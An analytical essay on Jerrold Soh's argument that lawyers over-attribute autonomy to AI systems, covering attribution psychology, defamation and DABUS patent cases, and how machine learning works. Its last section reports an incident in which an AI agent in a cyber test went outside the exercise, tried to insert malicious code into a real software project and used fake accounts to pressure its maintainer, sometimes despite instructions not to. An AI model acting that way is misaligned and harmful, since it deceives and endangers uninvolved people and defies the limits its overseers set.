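# Jerrold Soh's "Legal Dispositionism and Artificially-Intelligent Attributions"

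## The question and the psychology behind it

When an AI system causes harm, the law has to settle who, if anyone, must answer for it. A common argument is that the people who built and ran the system are not at fault, because it acted by itself, and that the system cannot be sued, because it is not a legal person. A legal person, such as a company, can hold rights and duties in its own name. On this view, the victim has no one to claim from. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, and many of them conclude that the law needs reform.

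In *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (*Legal Studies*, 2023), Jerrold Soh thinks the argument goes wrong at its first step, and uses psychology to explain why so many people find that step convincing. Singapore Management University (2026) lists Soh as an assistant professor of law, with degrees in law and economics, who applies computational and empirical methods to legal questions. The journal accepted the article in December 2022, and the article's claims cover only the AI systems of that time.

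The argument is flawed even before the psychology comes in. Law often makes one person answer for what another did. A company can be liable for its employee's wrongs, a landlord for a tenant's nuisance, and the keeper of an animal for its bite. So "the AI did it" doesn't by itself excuse anyone. Soh thinks the real difficulty is applying such rules, which usually depend on ideas like control, to a thing that nobody appears to control. Much then depends on that appearance of autonomy.

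### Character and circumstances

Attribution theory is the psychological study of how people explain behaviour and assign causes and responsibility for it. In *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, a short blog summary of the article, Soh uses the example of a student who fails a test to distinguish two outlooks. People might blame the student's lack of ability or effort, a test that was too hard or examined the wrong things, or trouble at home. Dispositionism explains behaviour mainly by the actor's inner character, wants and choices, while situationism explains it mainly by the actor's circumstances. A teacher who blames laziness without looking at the test commits the fundamental attribution error, which means attributing behaviour to character while overlooking circumstances.

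Soh uses "disposition" in the psychologists' sense, to mean character. Philosophers use the word much more broadly, for any property that shows itself under the right conditions, such as the fragility of a glass that breaks when dropped. Every AI system has dispositions in the philosophers' sense, which is consistent with Soh's argument. The dispute is over whether an AI system has anything like a character or will of its own.

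Dispositionism is understandably attractive in law because it treats conduct as the product of character, and so as evidence of character that can justify blame. On this view, someone who keeps a dropped wallet must be dishonest and therefore deserves the legal consequences. Soh argues that legal fault often rests on such inferences, through notions such as intention, control and consent.

Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, review three explanations for why people make the error. The actor is easier to see than the surroundings, it is comforting to believe that people get what they deserve, and humans may be oversensitive to signs of agency, so that movement alone can make them see a will behind it. The third explanation is the most worrying for machines. Edwards and Edwards also note that the error is strong in Western cultures and does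 not seem to be universal. This barely affects Soh's argument, since most of the judges in the article sit in England or Australia, but "people" in what follows is shorthand for people in Western cultures.

### Milgram, and what is left of Milgram

The most famous evidence for situationism comes from experiments the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. Volunteers thought they were helping with a memory study. Each played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on word pairs and gave the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, at a higher voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, the teacher could hear the learner's scripted cries of pain from a tape recorder, yet 65 per cent of the volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, as *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*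 (2018) recounts. The sample was small. In the first experiment Milgram reported, 26 of 40 people went that far, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

Situationists attributed the volunteers' obedience mostly to the experimenter's authority, the small steps from harmless to seemingly deadly shocks, and the confusion of the situation. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reports that critics have since gone through the archives, and that historians have found that Milgram adjusted the procedure to get high compliance and cut the teaching film to favour scenes of obedience, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports a similar finding and a rival interpretation, that the volunteers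 were willingly helping science, which they considered a good cause.

The newest criticism comes from the psychologists David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who listened to tapes of 136 sessions. Petrova (2026) describes their findings in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. The instructions prescribed five steps for every shock, including reading out the question and announcing the voltage. None of the volunteers who went to the maximum voltage followed the steps throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Volunteers who eventually quit broke it in 30.6 per cent of theirs.

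These criticisms weaken the claim about obedience more than the claim about circumstances. If many volunteers realised the shocks were fake, the 65 per cent figure is weak evidence of how readily people will kill on command. But Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the volunteers were under something close to coercion, with an experimenter who sat silent while the memory study broke down, and that is still an explanation by circumstances. Lönnqvist, a severe critic, grants that the experiments have merit as demonstrations of situational influence. Milgram also ran 24 versions, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) points out that a clear majority gave every shock in only some of them, so changing the set-up changed what people did. Still, about a third of the volunteers in the best-known version refused to finish, in the same room and under the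 same orders as everyone else.

Results like these fit interactionism, the view that character and circumstances produce behaviour together. Soh reports that social psychologists have moved towards this view from stronger forms of situationism, though they still disagree about how much each factor contributes. Soh also acknowledges the earlier waves of criticism of Milgram and says that the thesis doesn't depend on strong situationism. Soh argues that lawyers give character too much weight and circumstances too little, although the law already excuses people who act under duress, such as with a gun to their head. Soh offers situationism as a "completing rather than competing" account of AI systems.

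A moderate version is enough for another reason. Milgram's volunteers came to the laboratory with characters he had not made, whereas an AI system, on Soh's account, brings nothing comparable, because people wrote its decision processes and keep rewriting them. A psychologist who thought that character explains most of what humans do could therefore still agree with Soh about machines.

### The argument

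Soh doesn't number the steps, but they come to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People over-explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances.
2. Lawyers reasoning about AI do the same, and this affects the outcome of legal disputes.
3. The choices of developers, operators and users fix the behaviour of current AI systems.

Therefore lawyers, judges and legislators should question claims that an AI system is autonomous, and should examine what those developers, operators and users contributed.

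Soh calls the kind of entity described in the third premise a "situational character", a term from the legal scholars Hanson and Yosifon for something driven more by outside forces than by inner ones.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about developers, operators and users, which could even support the conclusion alone. If AI systems did have wills of their own, a lawyer who described them that way would be right, and there would be no error for psychology to explain. The psychology adds a reason to distrust impressions of autonomy. If people see character everywhere, including where there is none, a judge's impression that a system is autonomous is poor evidence that it is.

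### Do people explain machines this way?

Evidence that observers misjudge other people doesn't show that they misjudge machines. For machines, Soh suggests a home experiment in which readers draw a face on a volleyball and name it. Two published studies provide firmer evidence.

Edwards and Edwards recruited 267 American adults online and analysed the answers of 231, after dropping those who failed the checks or opposed legal medical marijuana. Each person watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising it. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot with a matching script and gestures. Viewers also learned that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. They then rated what the speaker "truly believes" about legalisation, from 1 (opposes it) to 7 (supports it).

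| Speaker | Position | Speech in favour | Speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Whether the speaker had a choice made no significant difference to the gap. The gap in the "assigned" rows should have shrunk towards zero, because an assigned speech is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Across chosen and assigned speeches, the gap was about twice as large for the robot as for the human (3.22 points against 1.63). Viewers were also more confident about the robot's true attitude than about the human's (4.95 against 4.42 on a seven-point scale).

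Edwards and Edwards decline to call this result an error, though it appears to match and even exceed what Soh would predict. Nobody knows what an assigned speaker privately thinks, so the viewers may have guessed right. The experiment also did not test whether they had overlooked the circumstances. And a robot, unlike a person, can hardly hold a belief at odds with what its makers programmed it to say, so perhaps viewers reasoned that the robot's programming is its attitude. A viewer who thinks this way has noticed the programmers and more or less agrees with Soh about how the machine works. The rating scale does not distinguish this viewer from one who imagines a mind inside Pepper, and it did not let viewers rate the programmers.

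Other findings hint that people don't treat robots quite as they treat each other. Viewers liked the robot better when its unpopular speech was an assignment than when it was a choice (4.71 against 3.91), so the circumstances had some effect. And when Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, asked people directly about seven kinds of cause, participants found them equally plausible for humans and robots in 46 of 58 cases. Edwards and Edwards read the exceptions as showing that people found goals and dispositions more plausible as causes when the actor was human. The experiment with Pepper therefore supports Soh on the pattern, at least for American viewers of one short video, but leaves open whether the pattern is a mistake.

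Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did ask people to rate a developer. They ran five studies with British and American adults, recruiting 50 to 160 for each. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a user's request, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss. In one version, the user orders the hack. In another, the user asks only for quick money, and the AI system chooses the method. In a third, the AI system also comes up with the goal. A later study, with 160 recruits, added a developer who had either ignored a warning from safety tests or failed to test properly.

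| Story | AI system | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 62.2 | 82.0 | not in story |
| AI system picks the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | not in story |
| AI system picks goal and method | 78.1 | 48.0 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored a warning | 54.3 | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| AI system picks the method, developer failed to test properly | 73.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 |

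The upper rows offer some support for Soh's view. When the AI system chooses the method in the story, readers see it as the main cause and the user as less of one. The stories also use the vocabulary Soh distrusts, such as "took the initiative" and "autonomously". However, the stories differ in their facts as well as their wording, since a user who orders a bank robbery has done something much worse than one who asks for money. The study can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the facts.

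The rows with a developer fit Soh's argument less well, because readers did not overlook the maker. They rated the developer who failed to test properly as at least as much of a cause as the AI system (the difference of 8.5 points just misses statistical significance) and as clearly more to blame, by 82.2 to 68.5. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the idea that people stop holding humans responsible once a machine acts autonomously. But the developer in these stories had always done something wrong, so the ratings may reflect the negligence more than any general readiness to consider the people behind a machine.

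Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that a human picked the hack after a vague request from an AI system. The human scored 92.7 as a cause, against 79.5 for the AI system in the same position, so people evidently make some allowance for a machine. But when the story split the AI system into a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, the user's score dropped from 50.9 to 25.0. This is the opposite of what Soh hopes for, which is that a closer look at the technology will draw attention back to the people involved, although the more technical description still had the tool acting "autonomously".

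So the study gives Soh mixed support. It fits a weak form of the first premise, that people readily treat an AI system as a cause in its own right and need a prompt to consider who built it, but not a strong form, that the system stops them from considering anyone else. Soh's advice is to supply that prompt, so it arguably requires only the weak form.

Neither study tested judges. Carro and Lagnado think lay opinion is relevant anyway, because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Soh borrows a distinction from the scholar Lloyd-Bostock between the quick attributions people make in everyday life and deliberate explanations of why someone broke a norm. Online participants given a short video or story mostly make the quick kind. A judge hears argument from both sides and has to write out reasons, which might correct a snap judgement or only rationalise it.

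## How courts describe algorithms, and whether the description decides the case

Judges have to explain their decisions in writing, so anyone can compare how they described an algorithm with what they decided. Soh opens with an English case about cricket, then makes this comparison for defamation and patents to show that lawyers treat algorithms as characters and that this affects the results.

### Miller v Jackson

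Villagers in Lintz, County Durham, had played cricket on a ground there since the early 1900s. In the 1970s a developer built houses next to it, and Mr and Mrs Miller bought one about 30 metres from the play. Balls kept landing on their property, even after the club put up a high fence. The Millers sued for damages and an injunction, a court order that would stop the cricket. A judge in Nottingham granted both, and the club appealed, according to The Open University's *Starting with law*.

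Soh points out how differently the three appeal judges told the story. Lord Denning, who sided with the club, described the Millers as newcomers who were no lovers of cricket, and the club as having done its very best to be polite. Lord Justice Lane described a ball that had just missed the window of a room where the couple's son was sitting. Lord Justice Cumming-Bruce wrote of balls "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens". On Soh's reading, Denning presented the Millers as having chosen their situation, while the other two judges presented them as victims of it. Those two also described the balls as if they moved on their own, although someone had hit them.

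The votes only partly fit this reading. Lane and Cumming-Bruce held the club liable and Denning did not, as their descriptions would suggest. But the law report of the Court of Appeal's *Miller and another v. Jackson and others* (1977) treats liability and the injunction as separate questions, and on the injunction Cumming-Bruce voted with Denning, so the cricket went on and the Millers got more money instead. Cumming-Bruce's description of the balls as thunderbolts even comes from the passage where he considers the injunction. In the full sentence, which The Open University quotes, the balls fall only "occasionally", and he weighs them against the villagers' enjoyment of "the manly sport".

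Describing a cricket ball as a thunderbolt does obscure the batsman's role, as Soh fears, but the judge who described it that way still held the club liable.

### Did Google publish it?

The search-engine cases are closer to Soh's subject. A defamation claimant must show that the defendant published the damaging material, which means intentionally communicating it to someone else. The defendant doesn't have to know that the material is defamatory. In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), two judges of the High Court of Australia repeat an old example of a defamatory letter that its writer locks in a drawer. If a thief breaks in and shows the letter around, the writer has not published it, but a writer who leaves it in a prominent place has.

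Courts have disagreed about whether a company can intend what its software displays. In *Metropolitan International Schools* (England, 2009) and *Bleyer* (New South Wales, 2014), judges held that Google had not published its search results, because no human had any input into them. The English judge wrote, "It has all been done by the web-crawling 'robots'". Soh contrasts these cases with *Trkulja v Google (No 5)* (Victoria, Australia, 2012).

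A gunman had shot Michael Trkulja, a former music promoter, in a Melbourne restaurant. A Google search for Trkulja's name brought up Trkulja's picture alongside those of known or alleged serious criminals (Sookman, *Search engines liability for defamation*, 2012). A jury found Google liable, and Justice David Beach upheld the verdict. According to Beach, the jury could conclude that Google intended to publish what its automated systems produced, "because that was what they were designed to do". Beach compared Google to a newsagent, who may not want to spread a libel but does mean to sell the newspaper (*Australian wins $208k from Google for defamation*, 2012).

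In a related 2015 case, Justice McDonald reasoned the same way. Google argued that its search engine ran without human input. McDonald replied that skilled programmers had written the algorithms and that the link between Trkulja's name and Melbourne's underworld was "no coincidence", according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Are search results defamatory*.

This contrast is Soh's best evidence. The search engine was the same and the common law rules were similar, but the judges who wrote about robots reached a different result from those who wrote about designers. Soh concedes that the facts differed, since Google had notice of the material in the Trkulja cases but not in *Metropolitan* or *Bleyer*. Trkulja's lawyers had asked Google to change its results in 2009, according to the BBC's *Google loses Australia 'gangland' defamation lawsuit*. But McDonald held that Google could be a publisher both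 before and after a complaint. So notice wasn't the formal ground for calling Google a publisher in Victoria, though it may have reduced sympathy for the company.

Notice did affect the outcome. Trkulja had also sued over an article that appeared in the search results, and that claim failed. Bright Law's *Google Inc liable for defamation* explains that Google had a defence called innocent dissemination, which protects people who pass on defamatory material without knowing what it contains. Trkulja therefore won A$200,000 over the images and nothing over the article. A description of the algorithm can't account for that split, because both claims concerned the same search engine and were decided in the same trial.

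Victoria's Court of Appeal accepted that a company can intend to publish an automated response, but still allowed Google's appeal against Justice McDonald's ruling, according to a High Court of Australia summary of the litigation. The High Court ruled in Trkulja's favour in 2018.

### Defteros, where everyone accepted the same description

George Defteros is a solicitor who acted for people involved in Melbourne's "gangland wars". In 2004 the police charged him with conspiracy to murder, and *The Age* ran an article about it. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, but in 2016 the article still came up in Google searches for his name. The search result itself was harmless, but Defteros argued that Google had published the article by linking to it. About 150 people followed the link that year. The trial judge awarded him A$40,000 and the Court of Appeal agreed, but the High Court reversed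 the decision by five votes to two.

Soh includes *Defteros* in the pattern, and writes that each court's reasoning depended on whether the judges saw the algorithm as an actor or as something people had made. The judgments don't support this very well. The trial judge wrote a long account of how the search engine crawls, indexes and ranks web pages, noting both that people at Google design it and that each search runs without human intervention. Neither side disputed this account on appeal, and the seven judges of the High Court of Australia all worked from it but still disagreed.

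| Judges | Google's part, as they saw it | Did Google publish the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiefel and Gleeson | Referred people to a page and helped them reach it | No |
| Gageler | Gave a helpful answer to a question the user had asked | No |
| Edelman and Steward | Built a search engine that worked as intended, but shared no plan with *The Age* | No |
| Keane | Ran a business that depends on people clicking the links | Yes |
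| Gordon | Took an active part by finding, indexing, ranking and linking the article | Yes |

Edelman and Steward's reasoning is the most awkward for Soh's argument. They accepted the point Soh wants judges to see, that the search engine was doing precisely what its designers intended, and still found for Google. They relied on a rule about joint wrongdoing, under which Google would share responsibility for the article *The Age* had published only if the two had a common intention to publish it. They held that Google had no more of a common intention with *The Age* than with any other site in its results.

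Soh might reply that the judges' comparisons were framings too. The trial judge compared Google to a librarian who fetches a book and hands it over with the page marked. Kiefel and Gleeson compared it to someone who gives directions to a shop that sells the magazine. Edelman and Steward imagined a guide who works for profit in an enormous library but is not employed by it. These comparisons surely made some difference, or at least made the conclusions easier to accept. But they all liken Google the company, not its algorithm, to a person, so even if framing explains the disagreement, it is not the kind of framing Soh warns about.

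*Defteros* does not rule out one of Soh's recommendations. Soh argues that once judges accept that algorithms produce what their programmers built them to produce, they can hold that search companies intentionally publish "those results". Nobody in *Defteros* disputed that Google had published its own search results. The dispute was about someone else's article that the results linked to, whereas in *Trkulja* the harm came from a page of pictures that Google's software had assembled. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2022) likewise warns readers that the majority's conclusions are limited.

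### DABUS

The patent cases have the most vivid language. DABUS is an AI system whose name stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". Its creator, Stephen Thaler, applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named DABUS as the sole inventor. The applications were part of the Artificial Inventor Project, a campaign to win patents for inventions without a human inventor. The project described DABUS as sentient, and the English application called it an "autonomous machine" that had "independently conceived" the invention.

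In Australia, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court heard the case and decided in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor under Australian law. He is not the Justice Beach who stressed human design in *Trkulja*, so the two rulings don't show one judge changing frames to suit the case. Jonathan Beach warned against treating algorithms as human and rejected the claim that DABUS was fully autonomous. But he accepted that it was "semi-autonomous", and assumed that it set its own goals and chose freely how to reach them. Soh comments that Beach gave no argument for the system's autonomy.

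On appeal in 2022, the Full Court of the Federal Court found no evidence for these assumptions and reversed the decision. It said the debate about AI inventors had "clouded consideration of the prosaic question" of what the words of the Australian patent legislation meant. This is about as close as a court has come to making Soh's complaint. Beach's decision is also the one where the description seems most likely to have changed the result, since Beach relied on the supposed reality of machine invention to read the statute generously. The Full Court, however, based its answer on the statute, and if an inventor has to be a human being, DABUS does not qualify however autonomous it is.

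The English Court of Appeal ruled against Thaler in 2021 by two to one. All three judges agreed that the Patents Act 1977 requires an inventor to be a person. The majority asked whether Thaler could claim the inventions as the machine's owner, and held that he could not because they knew of no rule of English law that gives the owner of a physical thing the ideas it produces. Lord Justice Birss dissented. The Act tells applicants to identify the inventor, and he thought Thaler had complied by stating an honest belief that there was no human inventor.

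Soh tests this dissent by imagining a fax machine that "autonomously" prints out a description of an invention, and an owner who tells the patent office that the machine invented it. Few people would accept that the owner honestly believed this. Anyone who accepts the same belief about DABUS as honest must therefore think DABUS has a capacity to invent that a fax machine lacks. The example exposes a hidden premise in Birss's dissent, but the majority shared it, since they accepted, as Soh notes, that DABUS had made the inventions. The premise therefore can't explain why the judges disagreed.

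Soh's reading of the majority is a little too flexible. Soh says that they framed DABUS as a mere machine, because they discussed it as property, and also that they never questioned its "dispositionist clothes". Both remarks have some basis in the judgment. But if a judgment contains both kinds of description, a reader who already knows the result can always pick the one that matches it.

The UK Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's further appeal in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* in December 2023, after Soh's article came out. The judges held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patents on what it produced. They assumed Thaler's account of DABUS was correct, and did not decide whether the law ought to allow patents on inventions that machines make by themselves. They added that the outcome might well have been different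 if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

That remark gives Soh's argument some unexpected support. Thaler may have been refused the patents because he called the system an "inventor" rather than a "tool." But he chose that description himself, and it mattered because it determined which legal claim the court had to consider, not because any judge had to be swayed by the image of a thinking machine. Describing the system as autonomous also hurt Thaler, whereas Soh mostly worries about companies that use such language to escape liability.

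### Cause or afterthought

Soh claims only that the framing of an algorithm in the defamation cases influences the analysis, and says it may not wholly determine it. Soh also allows that differences between the English and Australian patent statutes explain some of the DABUS results. The claim about framing is still a causal one, and a handful of chosen judgments is weak evidence for it. They can show that judges use this language and that it sometimes accompanies a particular result. The judgments are also less independent than they seem, because McDonald followed David Beach's ruling in *Trkulja*, and Beach later sat on the Court of Appeal that ruled against Google in *Defteros*.

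A further difficulty is that judges usually write their reasons after they know how they will decide, so the decision may shape the description. Judges have every reason to write about designers if they think Google should pay, and about robots if they think it should not. Soh partly accepts this, warning that people can manipulate descriptions of AI to promote "a desired legal conclusion" and suggesting that motivated reasoning may lie behind the choice between "automation" and "autonomy". Elsewhere in the article, however, Soh treats the description as coming first and misleading the judge.

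If descriptions of algorithms mislead judges, Soh's remedy of better descriptions should lead to better decisions. But if judges pick descriptions to suit decisions they have already made, a judge who can no longer write about robots will find another reason for the same decision. Even then, the language could do harm later, because other courts follow written reasons and may base a decision on a phrase that had no effect on the original one.

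An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give judges the same case file about a search engine, with the system called "automated" in half the copies and "autonomous" in the other half, and ask whether the company published the search result. If the rulings differed, the word would be the cause. To test for rationalisation, researchers could keep the technology the same, vary how sympathetic the claimant is, and ask judges to describe the system in their own words. If judges who felt sorry for the claimant wrote more about programmers, the preferred outcome would be shaping the description. Carro and Lagnado's bank-hack study can't settle this because it varied the facts along with the wording.

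Existing judgments could still help if researchers collected all the search-engine cases and not just the striking ones. Readers who didn't know the results could rate only the passages that describe the technology, and researchers could then see how well those ratings predicted who won. Transcripts of the hearings would be better evidence, since judges ask their questions before they write their reasons. Soh's article includes no analysis of this kind. The cases so far support the claim that lawyers often describe algorithms as actors, but they give much weaker support to the claim that these descriptions decide disputes. *Metropolitan*, *Bleyer* and Jonathan Beach's judgment are the most likely examples of the description affecting the result, while *Defteros* and the English DABUS rulings mostly count against such an effect.

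### Choosing a description on purpose

Soh returned to these questions two years later in the chapter *AI characterisations and their legal implications* (2025). In the abstract, Soh gives three reasons why AI is hard to characterise in law: the answers depend on one's perspective, the field relies on inexact human metaphors, and it is difficult to say how autonomous a system is. Lawyers will therefore always have several plausible characterisations to choose from, and scholars have already likened AI systems to things, entities and persons. Soh calls on regulators and judges to be more deliberate and to choose characterisations "aligned with their intended legal outcomes".

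Soh now seems to recommend choosing the description with the outcome in mind. This is in tension with the 2023 article, which argues that one description is more accurate than its rival, asks for an account of AI "based on fact rather than fiction", and objects that easily manipulated descriptions shape legal outcomes.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different questions. Whether an AI system has a will of its own is a question of fact, and some answers are better than others. Whether the law should class it as a product, a service or something new is partly a matter of policy. The law treats a company as a person though nobody believes it has a mind, and the 2023 article already accepts this. A legislator can likewise choose a category for AI systems because of its consequences, as long as nobody treats the category as a factual finding about the technology.

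The advice is riskier for judges. Picking a category to serve a statute's purpose is ordinary legal work, but a judge who first decides that Google should win and then looks for a description that supports that result is doing a more deliberate version of what Soh criticised in 2023.

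## Whether AI systems are autonomous

Soh's third premise is that developers, operators and users determine what an AI system does. Calling the system autonomous may mean only that no human was at the controls when something went wrong, though the word seems to contradict the premise.

### One word, two meanings

In law, autonomy means self-government, but in engineering it usually means that a machine can operate without continuous human input. Soh illustrates the difference with J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. Since 2016, the standard has avoided the word "autonomy" even for the highest level. The engineers explain, in a passage Soh quotes, that in jurisprudence the word means a capacity for self-governance, which even the most advanced driving systems lack because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Most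 legal writers on self-driving cars use the standard's levels, but many of them still use the word "autonomy".

In the standard, the engineers' sense of "autonomous" is having the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". Soh points out that this would cover a thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating on without anyone's help. But nobody thinks a thermostat governs itself. So a lawyer who takes "autonomous" from an engineering document and concludes that no human was responsible has changed the meaning of the word. This point is one of the safest in the article because it doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

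The thermostat example shows that the engineers' bar for autonomy is low, but it doesn't show that all systems above that bar are alike. A system could fall between a thermostat, which has one response to a cold room, and a self-governing person. It could get its goal from someone else and work out for itself how to reach it, like the AI system in Carro and Lagnado's story that hacked bank accounts because a user wanted quick money.

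### What a learned "preference" is

To explain how AI systems reach their outputs, Soh imagines a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. A programmer could write the formula by hand:

score = 2 × past offences + 3 × violent past offences + 1 × age at first conviction

Or a computer could work out the weights from records of earlier offenders, which is what machine learning means here. Soh's example of a learned formula is:

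score = 1.0 × past offences + 1.5 × violent past offences − 0.1 × age at first conviction

Take someone with four past offences, one of them violent.

| Formula | First convicted at 20 | First convicted at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8 + 3 + 20 = 31 | 8 + 3 + 30 = 41 |
| Learned | 4 + 1.5 − 2 = 3.5 | 4 + 1.5 − 3 = 2.5 |

The two formulas use different scales, so the scores of 31 and 3.5 can't be compared directly. But a later first conviction makes a person look more dangerous under the hand-written formula and less dangerous under the learned one. Soh says the hand-written formula would be wholly unsuited to real use, and its treatment of age is one reason. For the person first convicted at 20, age adds 20 of the 31 points, more than all the crimes together.

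A procedure such as gradient descent produced the minus sign in the learned formula; no programmer typed it. The procedure starts with arbitrary weights, often zero, compares the formula's predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. To see how a sign can flip, suppose the records count re-offending as 1 and not re-offending as 0. For each person, the computer multiplies the error by a small step size, say 0.001, and by each of that person's figures, then adds each result to the corresponding weight.

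The first person, described above, was first convicted at 20 and did re-offend. All the weights start at zero, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 1. The weights then become 0.004 for past offences, 0.001 for violent ones and 0.020 for age. The second person has one non-violent offence, was first convicted at 40 and did not re-offend. The formula now predicts 0.004 + 0.8 = 0.804, which is too high, and the correction changes the weights to about 0.003, 0.001 and −0.012. After only two people, the formula gives lower scores to those first convicted at an older age. Real training uses far more records and many more rounds, but the age weight becomes negative in the same way.

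Soh concludes that the tool "prefers" people without violent offences only in the sense that its formula gives violent offences the largest weight. But the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much a factor affects the tool's predictions, because it depends on the units used. Measuring age in decades instead of years would change age's weight from −0.1 to −1.0 without changing any predictions.

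Neural networks, the technology behind modern chatbots, chain together a great many calculations of this kind. Their designers call the parts "neurons" and use terms like "attention" and "memory", but Soh warns that these names describe arithmetic. "Attention", for example, means giving more weight to the outputs of certain parts of the network.

But showing that a preference consists of weights doesn't show that it isn't a preference. People have preferences even though no single brain cell does. Soh asks what changes when someone links a hundred thousand regressions together, and expects the answer "nothing", but the same reasoning would wrongly suggest that nothing changes when brain cells are linked together. Soh leaves aside whether machines in general can think, and relies on more specific contrasts with humans. A trained formula stays fixed until someone retrains it, the same inputs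 always produce the same outputs, and the system can't go beyond its programmed task. These are claims about technology, so they can be tested against later systems.

### From "opaque" to "autonomous"

Finding out why a network with billions of weights produced a given output can be prohibitively difficult. But that difficulty does not by itself show that nobody could have predicted the output, that nobody controlled it, or that the system decided for itself.

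Soh accepts that AI systems are opaque and that this is a serious problem for victims, who often have to prove a specific defect and find the person at fault. But opacity reflects what observers know about a system, and doesn't show that the system itself is autonomous. Soh compares AI to the legal system, which baffles most laypeople and surprises even the best lawyers, though nobody infers that it acts autonomously and deserves rights of its own. The comparison is slightly weak because the legal system includes judges, who do have wills. A roulette wheel would be a better example, since players can't predict the result but don't think the wheel chooses it.

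The objection is sound, but it also weakens the case against machine autonomy. If a neuroscientist could one day explain each of a person's decisions from the state of their brain, the law would still regard that person as autonomous. So Soh's point that a machine's dispositions are mathematical, and that mathematics can explain them, doesn't count against the machine's autonomy.

Daria Kim, of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, makes a parallel argument about tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023). Kim begins with the policy assessments behind the European Commission's proposed AI rules. These assessments list autonomy, opacity and unpredictability among the features of AI that make it hard to trace damage to a person.

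Kim disputes all three descriptions. A human may be absent while a system carries out its task, but people planned and configured the computation beforehand, so "automation" is the proper word. A self-driving car that leaves the road does so because it applied a definite calculation to its inputs, using parameters that came from the chosen model, the training data and the learning algorithm. A system that keeps adapting is unpredictable mainly because of the environment it meets, not because it is free to choose.

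On this account, humans still have control, but it is spread across so many people that it is hard to see. Kim therefore prefers to speak of "AI-mediated" harm instead of harm "caused by" AI, and compares it to a brick that falls on a pedestrian. Gravity, bad engineering, the pedestrian's choice of route or someone's malice may all have contributed, and courts already have ways of dealing with harm that has several causes.

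Soh and Kim largely agree about the technology, but only Soh offers a psychological explanation of why lawyers misunderstand it. Kim's argument could succeed even if attribution theory were false. New technology could undermine both arguments, because Kim writes that a machine-learning system "cannot violate constraints and instructions", and Soh similarly writes that AI systems "cannot act beyond what they are programmed to do".

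### Agents that choose their own means

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a case that tests both statements. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by using a computer themselves. In a cybersecurity exercise, the agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, involved real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

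The test conditions contributed a good deal to what the agent did. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told it to keep away from outsiders. A lawyer following Soh's advice would look for these facts. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs it went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong.

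Whether this refutes Soh depends on what "programmed to do" means. If it means only that every step the agent took was the output of a program running as written, Soh's claim is true of all software, whatever it does, and so doesn't show whether the developers controlled a particular outcome. But the phrase ordinarily means that a system does what its makers specified, or at least roughly what they had in mind, and in that sense the claim is false of the agents of 2026.

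Kim's statement likewise holds in some cases and not others. A network can't decide to ignore a cost function, the article's example, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Instructions in English don't bind a model in this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though, when asked directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, which greatly reduced the attacks, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

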